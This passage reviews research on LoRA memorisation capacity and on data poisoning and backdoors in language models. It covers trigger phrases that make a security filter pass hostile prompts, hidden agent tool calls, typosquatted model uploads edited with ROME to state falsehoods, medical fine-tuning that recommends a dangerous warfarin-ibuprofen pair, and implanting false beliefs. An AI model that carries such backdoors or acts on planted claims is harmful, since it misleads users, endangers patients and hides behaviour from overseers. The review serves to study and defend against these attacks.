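The number of tokens or phone numbers a model can memorize depends on the kind of text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random data. Knowledge of language doesn't help to predict a random sequence, so a model that predicts one better than chance must have stored information about it. They estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

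Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the same method to adapters. Each of their training sequences consisted of 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048. One such token holds 11 bits, so a sequence $x$ holds 704. If the fine-tuned model gives the sequence a probability $p(x)$, the number of stored bits is

$$m(x) = \max\left(0,\ 704 + \log_2 p(x)\right)$$

A model has stored all 704 bits of a sequence if it predicts the sequence perfectly, with $p(x)=1$, and none if it predicts no better than chance. Tan and colleagues added up the bits over all the sequences for each of several dataset sizes, and took the largest total as the adapter's capacity.

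On a small 2.2-million-parameter model, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained parameter, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40 and a rank-1 adapter stored 2.39. Rank-1 adapters on two larger models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits. These values were still rising when training stopped, so they are lower bounds. They are fairly close to the 2-bit estimate that Thinking Machines used. Tan and colleagues calculate that a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes of random data.

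Adapters also stored more per parameter on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, than on the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Among adapters of roughly equal size on the small model, feed-forward adapters stored 3.06 bits per parameter and attention adapters stored 2.03. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figures were 2.27 and 0.53, and with a different training setting the attention adapter stored nothing measurable. Thinking Machines also found that adapters on the attention layers alone learned less than feed-forward adapters of about the same size.

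Lin and colleagues put their adapters only on the attention layers, but limited capacity doesn't explain why their longer keys failed, even at the lowest of these figures. A random key of 10,000 letters and digits holds about 60,000 bits. In a typical model of Gemini Nano's size, with 24 layers of width 2,048, a rank-4 adapter on the attention layers would have about 1.6 million parameters. At 0.53 bits per parameter, it could hold about 830,000 bits, or about 14 times as many as the longest key.

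*Memorization for Good* (2023) gives another reason to doubt that storage was the limit. GPT-2, a small, old model, memorised 3,000-token messages in 1,673 training passes with only 10,000 free parameters, and in 184 passes with 100,000. That experiment restricted training differently from LoRA, but the extra parameters mainly saved time. Lin and colleagues' adapters probably had room for the longer keys, and their training ended before they had memorised them.

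Having enough capacity to store the text doesn't guarantee exact recall either. The smallest phone book Xu and colleagues used for Qwen had about 100 numbers, or some 3,300 bits. Their rank-1 adapter had at least 8,000 parameters, enough for about 16,000 bits at 2 bits per parameter. Yet it averaged only 2.3% over eight phone books, so even if it scored zero on the other seven, it returned at most 19 of those 100 numbers.

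### Where the measurements disagree

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, ran phone-book tests on the same two 8-billion-parameter models, with ranks from 2 to 1,024. They also trained the models on false statements that contradicted what the models had already learned. Higher-rank adapters could store more, but at any given rank accuracy fell sharply once there was too much to store. Feed-forward adapters did better than attention adapters. These results all agree with the other studies.

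They disagree with Tan and colleagues about efficiency. Tan and colleagues found that storage per parameter rose with rank, at least up to rank 16. Back and colleagues found that it peaked at about rank 4 and then declined. They measured it as

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{T_{\max}}{N}$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that an adapter could hold while its score stayed above a chosen threshold, and $N$ is its number of parameters.

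At least part of this decline may come from the test. Back and colleagues used at most 20,000 tokens in this comparison. Once an adapter can hold all of them, $T_{\max}$ can't grow, while $N$ keeps rising with the rank. They also gave every rank the same number of training steps, although a large adapter with more text to store may need more. Tan and colleagues trained for much longer and gave credit for partly learned sequences, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

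Training time may also explain another of Back and colleagues' results. A single rank-32 adapter did poorly on a phone book of 64,000 tokens. Eight rank-4 adapters with the same total number of parameters did well when each held an eighth of the phone book and the program always chose the right one. But each small adapter apparently had as many training steps as the large one, so the eight together got eight times as much training.

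*Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) reports that LoRA reaches a limit on random data. Sahasrabudhe trained GPT-2 on 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings. In the harder version, where each prompt had five correct answers, the loss of a rank-256 adapter ended 3.15 above the lowest possible value, compared with 1.47 for full fine-tuning. Sahasrabudhe attributes this to limited capacity, but it seems more likely that LoRA learned the pairs more slowly and that training stopped too early for both methods. 40,000 strings of this kind hold about 1.7 million bits, and a rank-256 adapter on GPT-2's attention layers would have some 9 million parameters. Full fine-tuning, which changes all 124 million parameters, also ended far from the lowest possible loss.

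*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) reports that methods such as LoRA fall behind full fine-tuning once training has to add more than a certain amount of information per trained parameter, roughly 1 bit or more for new knowledge. This threshold is lower than most of Tan and colleagues' figures, but the two are compatible if learning slows before an adapter is full. Thinking Machines saw this in their experiments, where low-rank adapters learned less efficiently but their loss kept falling.

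### Text from ordinary training data

Privacy studies measure how often a fine-tuned model repeats passages from its training data that nobody meant it to memorise. They find that models fine-tuned with LoRA memorise less than fully fine-tuned models, but their estimates of the difference vary widely.

In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, generated 1,000 texts from each model, and searched them for copied passages. When each training text appeared 20 times in the data, more than half of the texts from the fully fine-tuned model contained paraphrased passages. With rank-16 adapters, the rate stayed close to zero.

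*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers added medical records to the training data, some of them ten times, then gave the model the beginning of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. For the repeated records, the success rate was zero at rank 4, 0.3% at rank 16, 21% at rank 64 and 49% at rank 256. It hardly rose after that, reaching 50% at rank 1,024. For records that appeared only once, it never exceeded 0.6%.

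Bossy and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 was too small to show the effect. The prompts may also matter. Wang and Li let their models write freely from a start-of-text marker, while Bossy and colleagues supplied the start of the passage they were looking for. Bossy and colleagues' test is more like triggering a planted response, which also depends on a particular prompt.

*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) tested only whether an observer could tell that a text was in the training data, which is a weaker test than exact recall. The observer's success rose with rank and levelled off at about rank 50. Exact recall in Bossy and colleagues' experiment was still rising well beyond rank 50, so a plateau in one measure doesn't imply a plateau in the other.

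Repetition can matter more than the size of the adapter. Tan and colleagues hid 36 random eight-digit identifiers in the training data for an otherwise ordinary task. Each identifier held 26.4 bits, so all 36 held less than 1,000, and the adapter had 2.2 million parameters. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored on average 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. At those averages, the chance of sampling the right identifier is about one in 4 million if it appeared once and one in six if it appeared 16 times.

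## How many attacker examples does it take?

The number of poisoned examples matters most when an attacker can only add text to someone else's dataset. Each example then has to get past the developer's checks, so more people can carry out an attack that needs only a few. An attacker who trains and publishes their own adapter can use as many examples as they like.

### A one-word answer

Lelle's security filter is the simplest case, because its preset response is a single word. The clean training data consisted of 546 prompts, each with a label for harmless or hostile. Lelle added hostile prompts that carried the trigger and the wrong label, then trained rank-16 adapters for two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5. The table shows how many hostile test prompts the filter labelled as harmless when the trigger was present:

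| Poisoned examples | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0%* | 6% |
| 5 | 0%* | 26% |
| 10 | 2%* | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100%* |
| 25 | 100%* | 100%* |

Figures with an asterisk come from one adapter, and the others are averages of three. An adapter trained only on clean data also scored 2%, so ten poisoned examples had no visible effect on the smaller model. With 25, which make up 4.4% of the combined training set, the attack worked every time. That adapter's accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as the clean adapter's.

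The larger model needed fewer examples, but the results near its threshold varied widely. With five examples, the three adapters scored 3%, 15% and 58%. Lelle quotes only the 58% in the introduction.

The 100% figure for the smaller model is also somewhat uncertain. Lelle later uses it as a baseline and describes it as an average of three adapters, but the main experiment trained three adapters at each count only for counts from 15 to 24 examples. The three trained on 24 examples averaged 94%.

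Twenty-five examples were not always enough, even for this task. The success rate was 53% when Lelle halved the adapter's rank, and 79% with a longer trigger made of common words. On Llama 3.2 1B, a model from a different family, the average was 71%, and one of the three adapters never got above 30%.

### What the model takes for the trigger

Lelle's main trigger was a short citation of a technical document. Lelle expected the model to learn the general form of such a citation, and tested this with 42 phrases that resembled the trigger to different degrees.

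With 50 poisoned examples, the filter let through every hostile prompt that carried the exact trigger. It let through 96% when the prompt cited a different document in the same series, and 90% when the citation had no section number. It let through only 17% when the prompt cited another organisation's standard in the same format. The smaller Qwen model had learned to react mainly to one token, the abbreviation that names the series.

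This wider reaction grew stronger with more examples. With 20 poisoned examples, new citations from the series were about half as effective as the exact trigger, and with 25 they were 92% as effective.

Llama adapters trained on the same data reacted to a different token, the common word that opens the trigger. In the two adapters where the attack mostly worked, 84% to 90% of hostile prompts got through with phrases starting with the same letters, compared with 6% to 10% with other phrases. Even a meaningless string of rare words worked if it began with those letters.

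With the longer trigger, the Qwen model didn't rely on any single token. It responded to slightly altered versions of the phrase 58% to 70% of the time, and almost never to anything else. Lelle can't explain why a model relies on one part of a trigger over another.

An attacker who writes the poisoned examples therefore doesn't fully control when the response appears. People who have never seen the trigger can produce the response by accident. A developer who finds the poisoned examples also can't use them to identify every input that will produce it.

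### Ten examples in a thousand

Lelle's model only had to choose between two words. Sun and colleagues tested open-ended writing, where the task itself was the only trigger. Their attacker wanted a model to include certain content, such as the name of a country, whenever a user asked for a poem. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned 12 open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

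Each model went through 16 versions of the attack, which varied the content and how the poisoned examples presented it. The average success rate was 38.8%. The most effective version against each model succeeded more than 70% of the time, except against Mistral-7B, where it reached 57%. The highest rate was 91.5%.

These figures cover only poems of about 500 words. On two story-writing tasks, the averages were 22.0% and 12.3%.

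Spillover on the poem task averaged 0.47%, but two models averaged more than 1.3%, and the worst single run reached 6.6%. The abstract's statement that spillover stays below 0.5% is true only of the overall average.

Sun and colleagues also found that longer outputs were harder to poison. The average success rate fell from 33.7% at 100 words to 26.0% at 500 and 11.4% at 1,000. These averages cover only the versions in which the attacker chose one fixed word or name and each poisoned example contained it once.

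The paper describes the decline as holding for every model and every kind of content, but its own follow-up experiment contradicts this. With Qwen-2-7B trained to mention a particular year, success fell from 35% at 100 words to 4% at 500, then rose to 13% at 1,000. Length is only part of the explanation, because changing one feature of how the poisoned examples were written moved success by as much as 49 percentage points in the same follow-up, with the task and length unchanged.

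Across 864 combinations of task, model and attack version, model size did not significantly predict attack success (correlation 0.05 after controlling for the other factors). On the poem task, though, the two largest models had the highest average success rates, 52% and 48%. The overall result is compatible with Lelle's finding that a larger model needed fewer examples, because Lelle compared two models from one family, while Sun and colleagues mixed five families and kept the number of examples fixed.

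The attacker's specification mattered far more. With ten poisoned examples, the average success rate on the poem task across the 12 models was 13% for one version of the attack and 78% for another. A developer who tested only the weaker version would badly underestimate the risk.

Results on one task also don't reliably predict results on another. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from an attack's specification whether its success would be high, medium or low. It was right 71% of the time on poems, but 48% and 38% on the two story tasks.

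Ten examples can teach a model either a fixed word or a general rule. In one version, each poisoned poem mentioned a year, with seven different years among them. The trained models used 39 different years on average, and 82% of these had not appeared in the poisoned examples. Searching a model's output for the exact content of known poisoned examples would miss most of these years.

In a small test with one model and one of the story tasks, doubling the attacker examples from 10 to 20 raised the attack's success rate in seven of eight versions. The largest rise was from 5% to 29%. In the eighth version, the rate fell from 20% to 9%, which may be chance.

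### Does low-rank training make poisoning easier?

On three of the models, Sun and colleagues found an average success rate of 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the changes in a small number of parameters, where ten examples have more influence.

However, they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, so a model may need more examples to learn the same thing at a lower rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 on GPT-3.5-turbo raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Much of the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning could therefore come from the learning rate.

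The developer also normally chooses whether to train the model on the responses alone or on the prompts as well. Including the prompts reduced average success from 38.6% to 17.7% on the same three models. The reduction was 33 points for one model and only 7 for another, so developers can't count on it.

### Count or proportion?

Studies often report what share of a dataset is poisoned, such as 4% or 1%. If that share determined whether an attack succeeds, a developer could protect a model by adding clean data, and large models would be the hardest to attack because they train on the most text.

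Souly and colleagues tested this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them write gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, a share about 20 times as large, with a similar result.

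They then ran fine-tuning experiments with between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. In one, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. In another, they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when the trigger was present. The success rate of the German attack passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

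A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuning results suggests that dataset size has a small effect. The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows roughly as

$$\log \log n$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset. Using natural logarithms, this goes from 1.93 at 1,000 examples to 2.44 at 100,000. If the number needed is proportional to it, a dataset 100 times larger calls for only about a quarter more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their data.

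The Llama experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. For every poisoned example, the researchers added one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. Half of the harmful requests in the training data were therefore always paired with compliance, and only the amount of unrelated data grew. The German experiment doesn't have this problem, because the clean and poisoned questions came from the same collection.

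*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for a more complicated behaviour, in which a model working as an agent secretly calls a software tool. Its 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, and success became common from about 1,000. Even when they made up 49% of the data, 750 poisoned examples were sometimes not enough. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the paper tests the effect of dataset size over a narrower range than the hundredfold one Souly and colleagues used.

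*Phantom Transfer* (2026), by contrast, found that the success of its attack followed the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number.

### When clean data strengthens the attack

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where neither the number of attacker examples nor their proportion is enough to predict the result. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a particular first name. The lists contained no German, but a model's output can carry traces of its instructions that another copy of the same model picks up in training.

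A fresh copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction in reply to prompts that didn't contain that name. Trained on both sets, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name and never when it didn't.

With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the attack's success rate was zero when none were poisoned, 59% when 30% were, and zero again when all were. The same share of poisoned lists could also work well in a large dataset and fail completely in a small one.

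Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name always appears together with the number task, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with German. Clean lists show the task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express the idea in a simple model:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

$L$ is how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1. There are $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$.

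With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. But with 500 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise $L$ above 0.25. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B began to learn the behaviour at about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones.

Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, although the formula implies that poisoned lists alone should never be enough.

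These results probably matter less for a response that the poisoned examples show directly. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small image classifier to read the digits 0 to 4 as a 7 whenever a white patch was present. It learned this almost perfectly with or without extra clean data. The clean data mattered only for extending the response to digits that the researchers had never poisoned, where it raised the rate of wrong 7s from 10% to 61%.

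Developers who check a suspicious batch of data by training a test model on it alone may find nothing, even if the same batch would implant a backdoor as part of the full dataset.

### When the proportion does matter

Some goals do depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage to a model's ability to predict text, with no trigger at all. They found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text approximately followed

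$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poisoned fraction of the training data, and $C$ and $a$ are positive numbers that depend on the model and the length of training. (This $a$ is unrelated to the one in the previous formula.) If an attacker adds a fixed amount of bad text and the developer adds more clean text, $\epsilon$ falls and so does the damage.

A likely reason for the difference is that clean data counteracts general damage more than it counteracts the response to a rare trigger. Every clean example trains the model to make the predictions that general damage disrupts. But a rare trigger hardly ever occurs in clean examples, so training on them does little to remove the model's response to it.

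### Why small numbers don't carry over to every goal

The published counts range from ten to several thousand:

| Study | What the attacker wanted | Poisoned examples | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Chosen content in a poem | 10 | 39% on average |
| Lelle | One of two labels | 15 (7B model), 23 (1.5B model) | Over 90% |
| Souly and colleagues | Answers in German | 50 to 90 | Over 80% |
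| *SilentCall* | A hidden tool call | About 1,000 | 90% or more in many runs |
| Clarke and colleagues | Answers in German, taught only through numbers | 5,000, plus clean data | 72% |

The table allows only a rough comparison, because the models vary in size and each study defines success differently. Souly and colleagues' figure comes from a GPT-3.5-turbo model trained on each example once, while Lelle, Sun and colleagues, and Clarke and colleagues trained their models on each example several times.

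The number of examples needed depends partly on how much the model has to learn. Lelle's filter already used both labels constantly, so the poisoned examples only had to teach it when to switch. Choosing between two labels takes one bit of information. Models can also already write the name of a country, so training only has to make that name more likely in a poem.

Lin and colleagues used a random 100-character key, no part of which the model could predict. With about 200 copies of one poisoned example, only their two largest adapters learned the key. Those copies all taught the same string, so they aren't comparable with 200 different examples.

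A complicated action may also need many examples because the model has to carry it out correctly in many different situations. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports results consistent with this. The trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the later stages of training when 0.01% or 0.0005% of the pretraining data was poisoned. Both poisoning rates are higher than the 0.00016% that was enough to make Souly and colleagues' largest model write gibberish. However, Souly and colleagues measured that result straight after pretraining, so the later training may account for some of the difference.

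A change of attitude is harder to implant than a word because it has to show up in answers to questions that the poisoned examples never covered. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several attack goals on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Attempts to change the sentiment of a model's answers succeeded at four sizes but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. Attempts to change a classification worked on most of the models, but their success rates on Llama-3.1-8B were only 2% to 15%. The same model was among the most vulnerable to an attack that stopped it from refusing requests, so a model's resistance to one kind of preset response is weak evidence that it will resist another.

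## Can false claims be implanted as well as fixed strings?

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security describe how they altered GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, in 2023. When asked who first landed on the moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin, who flew in space but never went to the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which is missing one letter of the real group's name. Hugging Face disabled the page after they revealed what they had done.

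The altered model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark was within 0.1% of the original's. Huynh and Hardouin take this as evidence that benchmarks can hardly detect such a change. But ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful statements, so it wouldn't detect widespread errors about history either. Mithril Security had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to launch a product for proving where models come from.

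Huynh and Hardouin didn't fine-tune the model on examples. They used a method called ROME (rank-one model editing), which calculates a change to a single weight matrix. In a feed-forward layer, a matrix $W$ takes in a vector $k$ that represents the subject of a sentence, such as the first man on the moon. It puts out a vector $v = Wk$, which carries what the model associates with that subject. The editor finds a vector $v'$ that leads to the false answer and replaces $W$ with

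$$W' = W + \frac{(v' - Wk)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $W'k = v'$, so the subject now leads to the false answer. The method picks the vector $u$ so that the matrix's outputs for other subjects stay almost the same.

The term ROME adds is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, the same form as a rank-1 LoRA addition. But LoRA learns its addition from training examples, while ROME needs only the statement the editor wants to change. ROME also requires access to the weights, so an attacker who can only slip examples into someone else's dataset can't use it. It suits claims that link one subject to one answer, but offers no obvious way to implant a tendency, such as discouraging vaccination with whatever argument fits the patient.

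In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of editing on a much larger set of claims, testing 1,025 false biomedical statements on four open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. One false statement was that insulin treats low blood sugar instead of high blood sugar. After the edits, the models gave a lower probability to the correct completion and a much higher one to the false completion, even when the researchers rephrased the prompt.

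Han and colleagues emphasise that they changed just 1.1% of the model's weights. In GPT-J, that is the size of one feed-forward matrix of about 67 million numbers. The change itself can be specified by a column and a row with about 20,000 numbers in total.

They also wrote 1,048 false statements, one for each question in a set from the US medical licensing exam. With these statements implanted, Llama-3 8B changed its answer to 36.0% of the questions. This figure counts any change of answer, whether or not the new answer followed from the false statement.

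Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to make BioGPT, a small biomedical model, bring up the wrong drugs in answers about breast cancer care. They tested both fine-tuning on poisoned examples and direct editing of the model. Fine-tuning produced better-written answers.

### Harmful advice about hospital patients

Yang and colleagues, whose vaccine and X-ray results showed why a clean-data control matters, ran the largest medical study of fine-tuning. They had GPT-4 shorten 1,200 discharge notes from a database of intensive-care patients. For each note, GPT-4 then wrote a normal and a harmful answer to each of three questions: whether the patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, which drug to prescribe, and which tests to order. The harmful answers argued against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen with the blood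 thinner warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or added unnecessary scans.

The researchers used 1,000 notes for training and kept about 200 for testing. They fine-tuned six open-weight models with the 4-bit variant of LoRA. They also fine-tuned GPT-4 and GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, which did not reject the harmful examples.

The table shows how often two of the models gave each kind of advice:

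| Advice | Llama-3.3 70B, original | Clean data | Poisoned data | GPT-4o, original | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the vaccine | 99.5% | 100% | 12.9% | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Take the dangerous drug pair | 3.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 40.0% | 36.3% | 100% | 43.3% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 79.5% | 73.6% | 97.0% | 64.2% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
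| X-ray | 74.0% | 87.6% | 100% | 60.2% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 36.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% | 29.9% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The drug result is the strongest evidence of harm, because the original models almost never recommended the dangerous pair. The effect on CT scans was much smaller, at 23 percentage points for Llama and 17 for GPT-4o compared with the clean-data models. Those models already ordered a CT scan for about three-quarters of patients.

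The vaccine result is harder to interpret because some of these patients were seriously ill, and a doctor might reasonably want to wait. The original models also differed widely, with GPT-4 recommending the vaccine for every patient and Llama-2 70B for very few. The poisoned examples clearly changed the advice, but we can't tell from the figures how many of the changed answers were medically wrong.

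All eight models were vulnerable. Yang and colleagues conclude that newer models are no more robust, and describe Llama-3.3 70B as more susceptible than the Llama 2 models. That is true of the drug question, but on the vaccine question the two newest models were the least affected. After poisoning, the other six recommended the vaccine for only 1.5% to 2.5% of patients.

The researchers also saw similar changes when they tested the models on a different kind of text: 200 patient summaries from published medical articles, none of which they had used for training.

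To check whether poisoning damaged the models' general medical ability, they gave three question-answering benchmarks to versions of GPT-4o that they had trained only on poisoned examples for one task. The table compares these with versions trained on clean examples for the same task:

| Task in training | MedQA, clean → poisoned | MedMCQA, clean → poisoned | PubMedQA, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
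| Vaccine | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Drug | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
| Tests | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

Yang and colleagues call the differences negligible, which is only partly right. The largest drop, 6.5 points on PubMedQA, may be chance, because the three clean models differed from one another by almost as much. The vaccine model's 3.7-point drop on MedMCQA is more likely to be real, because it is almost four times its standard error and the three clean models were within about a point of each other on that benchmark. Still, someone who downloaded only the poisoned model would have no clean version to compare it with, and a score of 69.9% wouldn't look suspicious.

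### Why the number of examples differs so much

Yang and colleagues found that their attack needed a large share of poisoned data. The harmful advice became more common as that share rose. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned, but for vaccines and ultrasounds it kept growing as they added more poisoned examples.

Dong and colleagues needed far fewer examples to train medical adapters that recommended an attacker's drug. They trained ChatGLM2, a Chinese-English model with 6 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs of medical questions and answers in Chinese. In about 100 of these pairs (1%), the question contained a set phrase asking for an effective drug, and the answer included a sentence recommending a made-up product. The attack then succeeded on over 92.5% of questions with the phrase. On 512 test questions without it, the worst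 adapter named the product about twice.

The models had to learn very different things in the two attacks. In Dong and colleagues' data, the set phrase always led to the same sentence. Like other rare triggers, the phrase appeared only in poisoned examples, so no clean example paired it with a different response.

Yang and colleagues' data had no such phrase. The clean and poisoned examples asked the same question about similar patients, and nothing in the question told the model which kind of answer to give. If a model simply copied the mixture it saw in training, its rate of vaccine recommendations would be

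$$R = (1-s)\,c + s\,h$$

where $s$ is the poisoned share, $c$ is the rate after training on clean data alone, and $h$ is the rate after training on poisoned data alone. Taking Llama-3.3 70B's figures of 100% and 12.9% for $c$ and $h$, a poisoned share of 1% would lower recommendations only to 99%. A share of 50% would lower them to 56%. Real models don't copy proportions so exactly, but the calculation shows why a small number of contradictory examples has little effect on a tendency.

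The harmful answers also had to vary. An argument against vaccinating a patient with kidney failure won't fit someone with a broken hip, so the model had to learn to build an argument from each patient's notes.

Another result from Dong and colleagues supports this explanation. The paper introduces two training methods, POLISHED and FUSION, but the 92.5% figure appears to come from an ordinary method that used one fixed phrase and one fixed sentence. POLISHED varied the wording, so that over 90% of the sentences naming the drug differed from one another. At the same 1% dose, it made the same medical model name the drug in under 20% of cases. The researchers didn't report a FUSION result for this model.

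A small share of poisoned examples isn't always enough to implant fixed wording, however. Dong and colleagues had to poison about 30% of a general dataset of 9,846 examples to make LLaMA models insert a web link using the ordinary method. With FUSION, poisoning 5% was enough to raise a 13-billion-parameter model's success rate from about 50% to nearly 100%. The researchers can't explain why ChatGLM2 was so much easier to poison.

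### Repeating a sentence or acting on a claim

Dong and colleagues' medical adapter probably learned only to repeat a sentence. It almost never recommended the made-up drug to patients who worded their requests for help differently, as it should have if it treated the drug as real and effective. An attacker who wants to keep a claim hidden needs it to appear only with the trigger, but a claim that the model treats as true would affect many ordinary answers.

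Yang and colleagues' models wrote different reasons for different patients instead of repeating a fixed sentence. But GPT-4o could already do this on request, without fine-tuning. When the researchers added a harmful instruction to the prompt, it recommended the vaccine for only 6.5% of patients and the dangerous drug pair for 61.2%. Fine-tuning may have taught it to act as if that instruction were always there. Yang and colleagues asked only the questions they had used in training, so their results don't show whether the models would also call vaccines dangerous in a school essay or a travel guide.

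Han and colleagues argue that their edited models were not just repeating the false statements, because the models also gave false answers to rephrased prompts and in new contexts. In one test, they let the models write freely about the topic of each statement, then used another language model to measure how similar the text was to the false statement. The similarity rose after the edits. However, a text can resemble a statement because it mentions the same drug and disease, without drawing any conclusion from the claim. The false claims also persisted when the researchers asked unrelated questions in between, but this was expected because a conversation doesn't change a model's weights.

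Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed harder tests in *Believe It or Not*. They count a claim as deeply believed if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. Belief in this sense implies nothing about whether a model has experiences.

Researchers tested 24 false claims on Llama 3.3 70B. Some were false versions of recent events, such as a claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others were plausible-sounding technical errors or plain contradictions of basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. AI safety researchers can use implanted claims to test, for example, how a model behaves when it wrongly thinks that nobody is evaluating it.

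The study compared putting the claim in the prompt, editing the weights directly with a newer method related to ROME, and synthetic document fine-tuning. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that present the claim as true, and the researchers fine-tune the target model on them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, and trained the model with LoRA. They used no trigger because they wanted the claim to affect everything the model wrote on the subject.

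Direct questions were a weak test. In one experiment, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how varied they were. Models trained only on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse on tasks that required using the claim. Researchers who test a model by asking a direct question in several ways could therefore mistake a shallow change for a deep one.

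The harder tests measured whether models applied the claim in tasks that didn't ask about it directly. For the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked for software for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. The maintenance estimate takes several steps of reasoning, because the model has to work out that hotter ovens wear out sooner and so cost more to maintain. Models trained on synthetic documents and models given the claim in the prompt usually gave answers consistent with the claim, but directly edited models usually did not.

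Some of these success rates cover only the answers that clearly fitted one version, because the researchers left out the rest. For events that happened after its training data ended, the original model also often preferred the false version, because the researchers had chosen real events that were surprising. A high success rate for claims about these events is therefore weak evidence that the training worked.

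### What happens under challenge

To test how firmly the models held the claims, Slocum and colleagues told them that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text written as if the claim were true, and had another language model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent.

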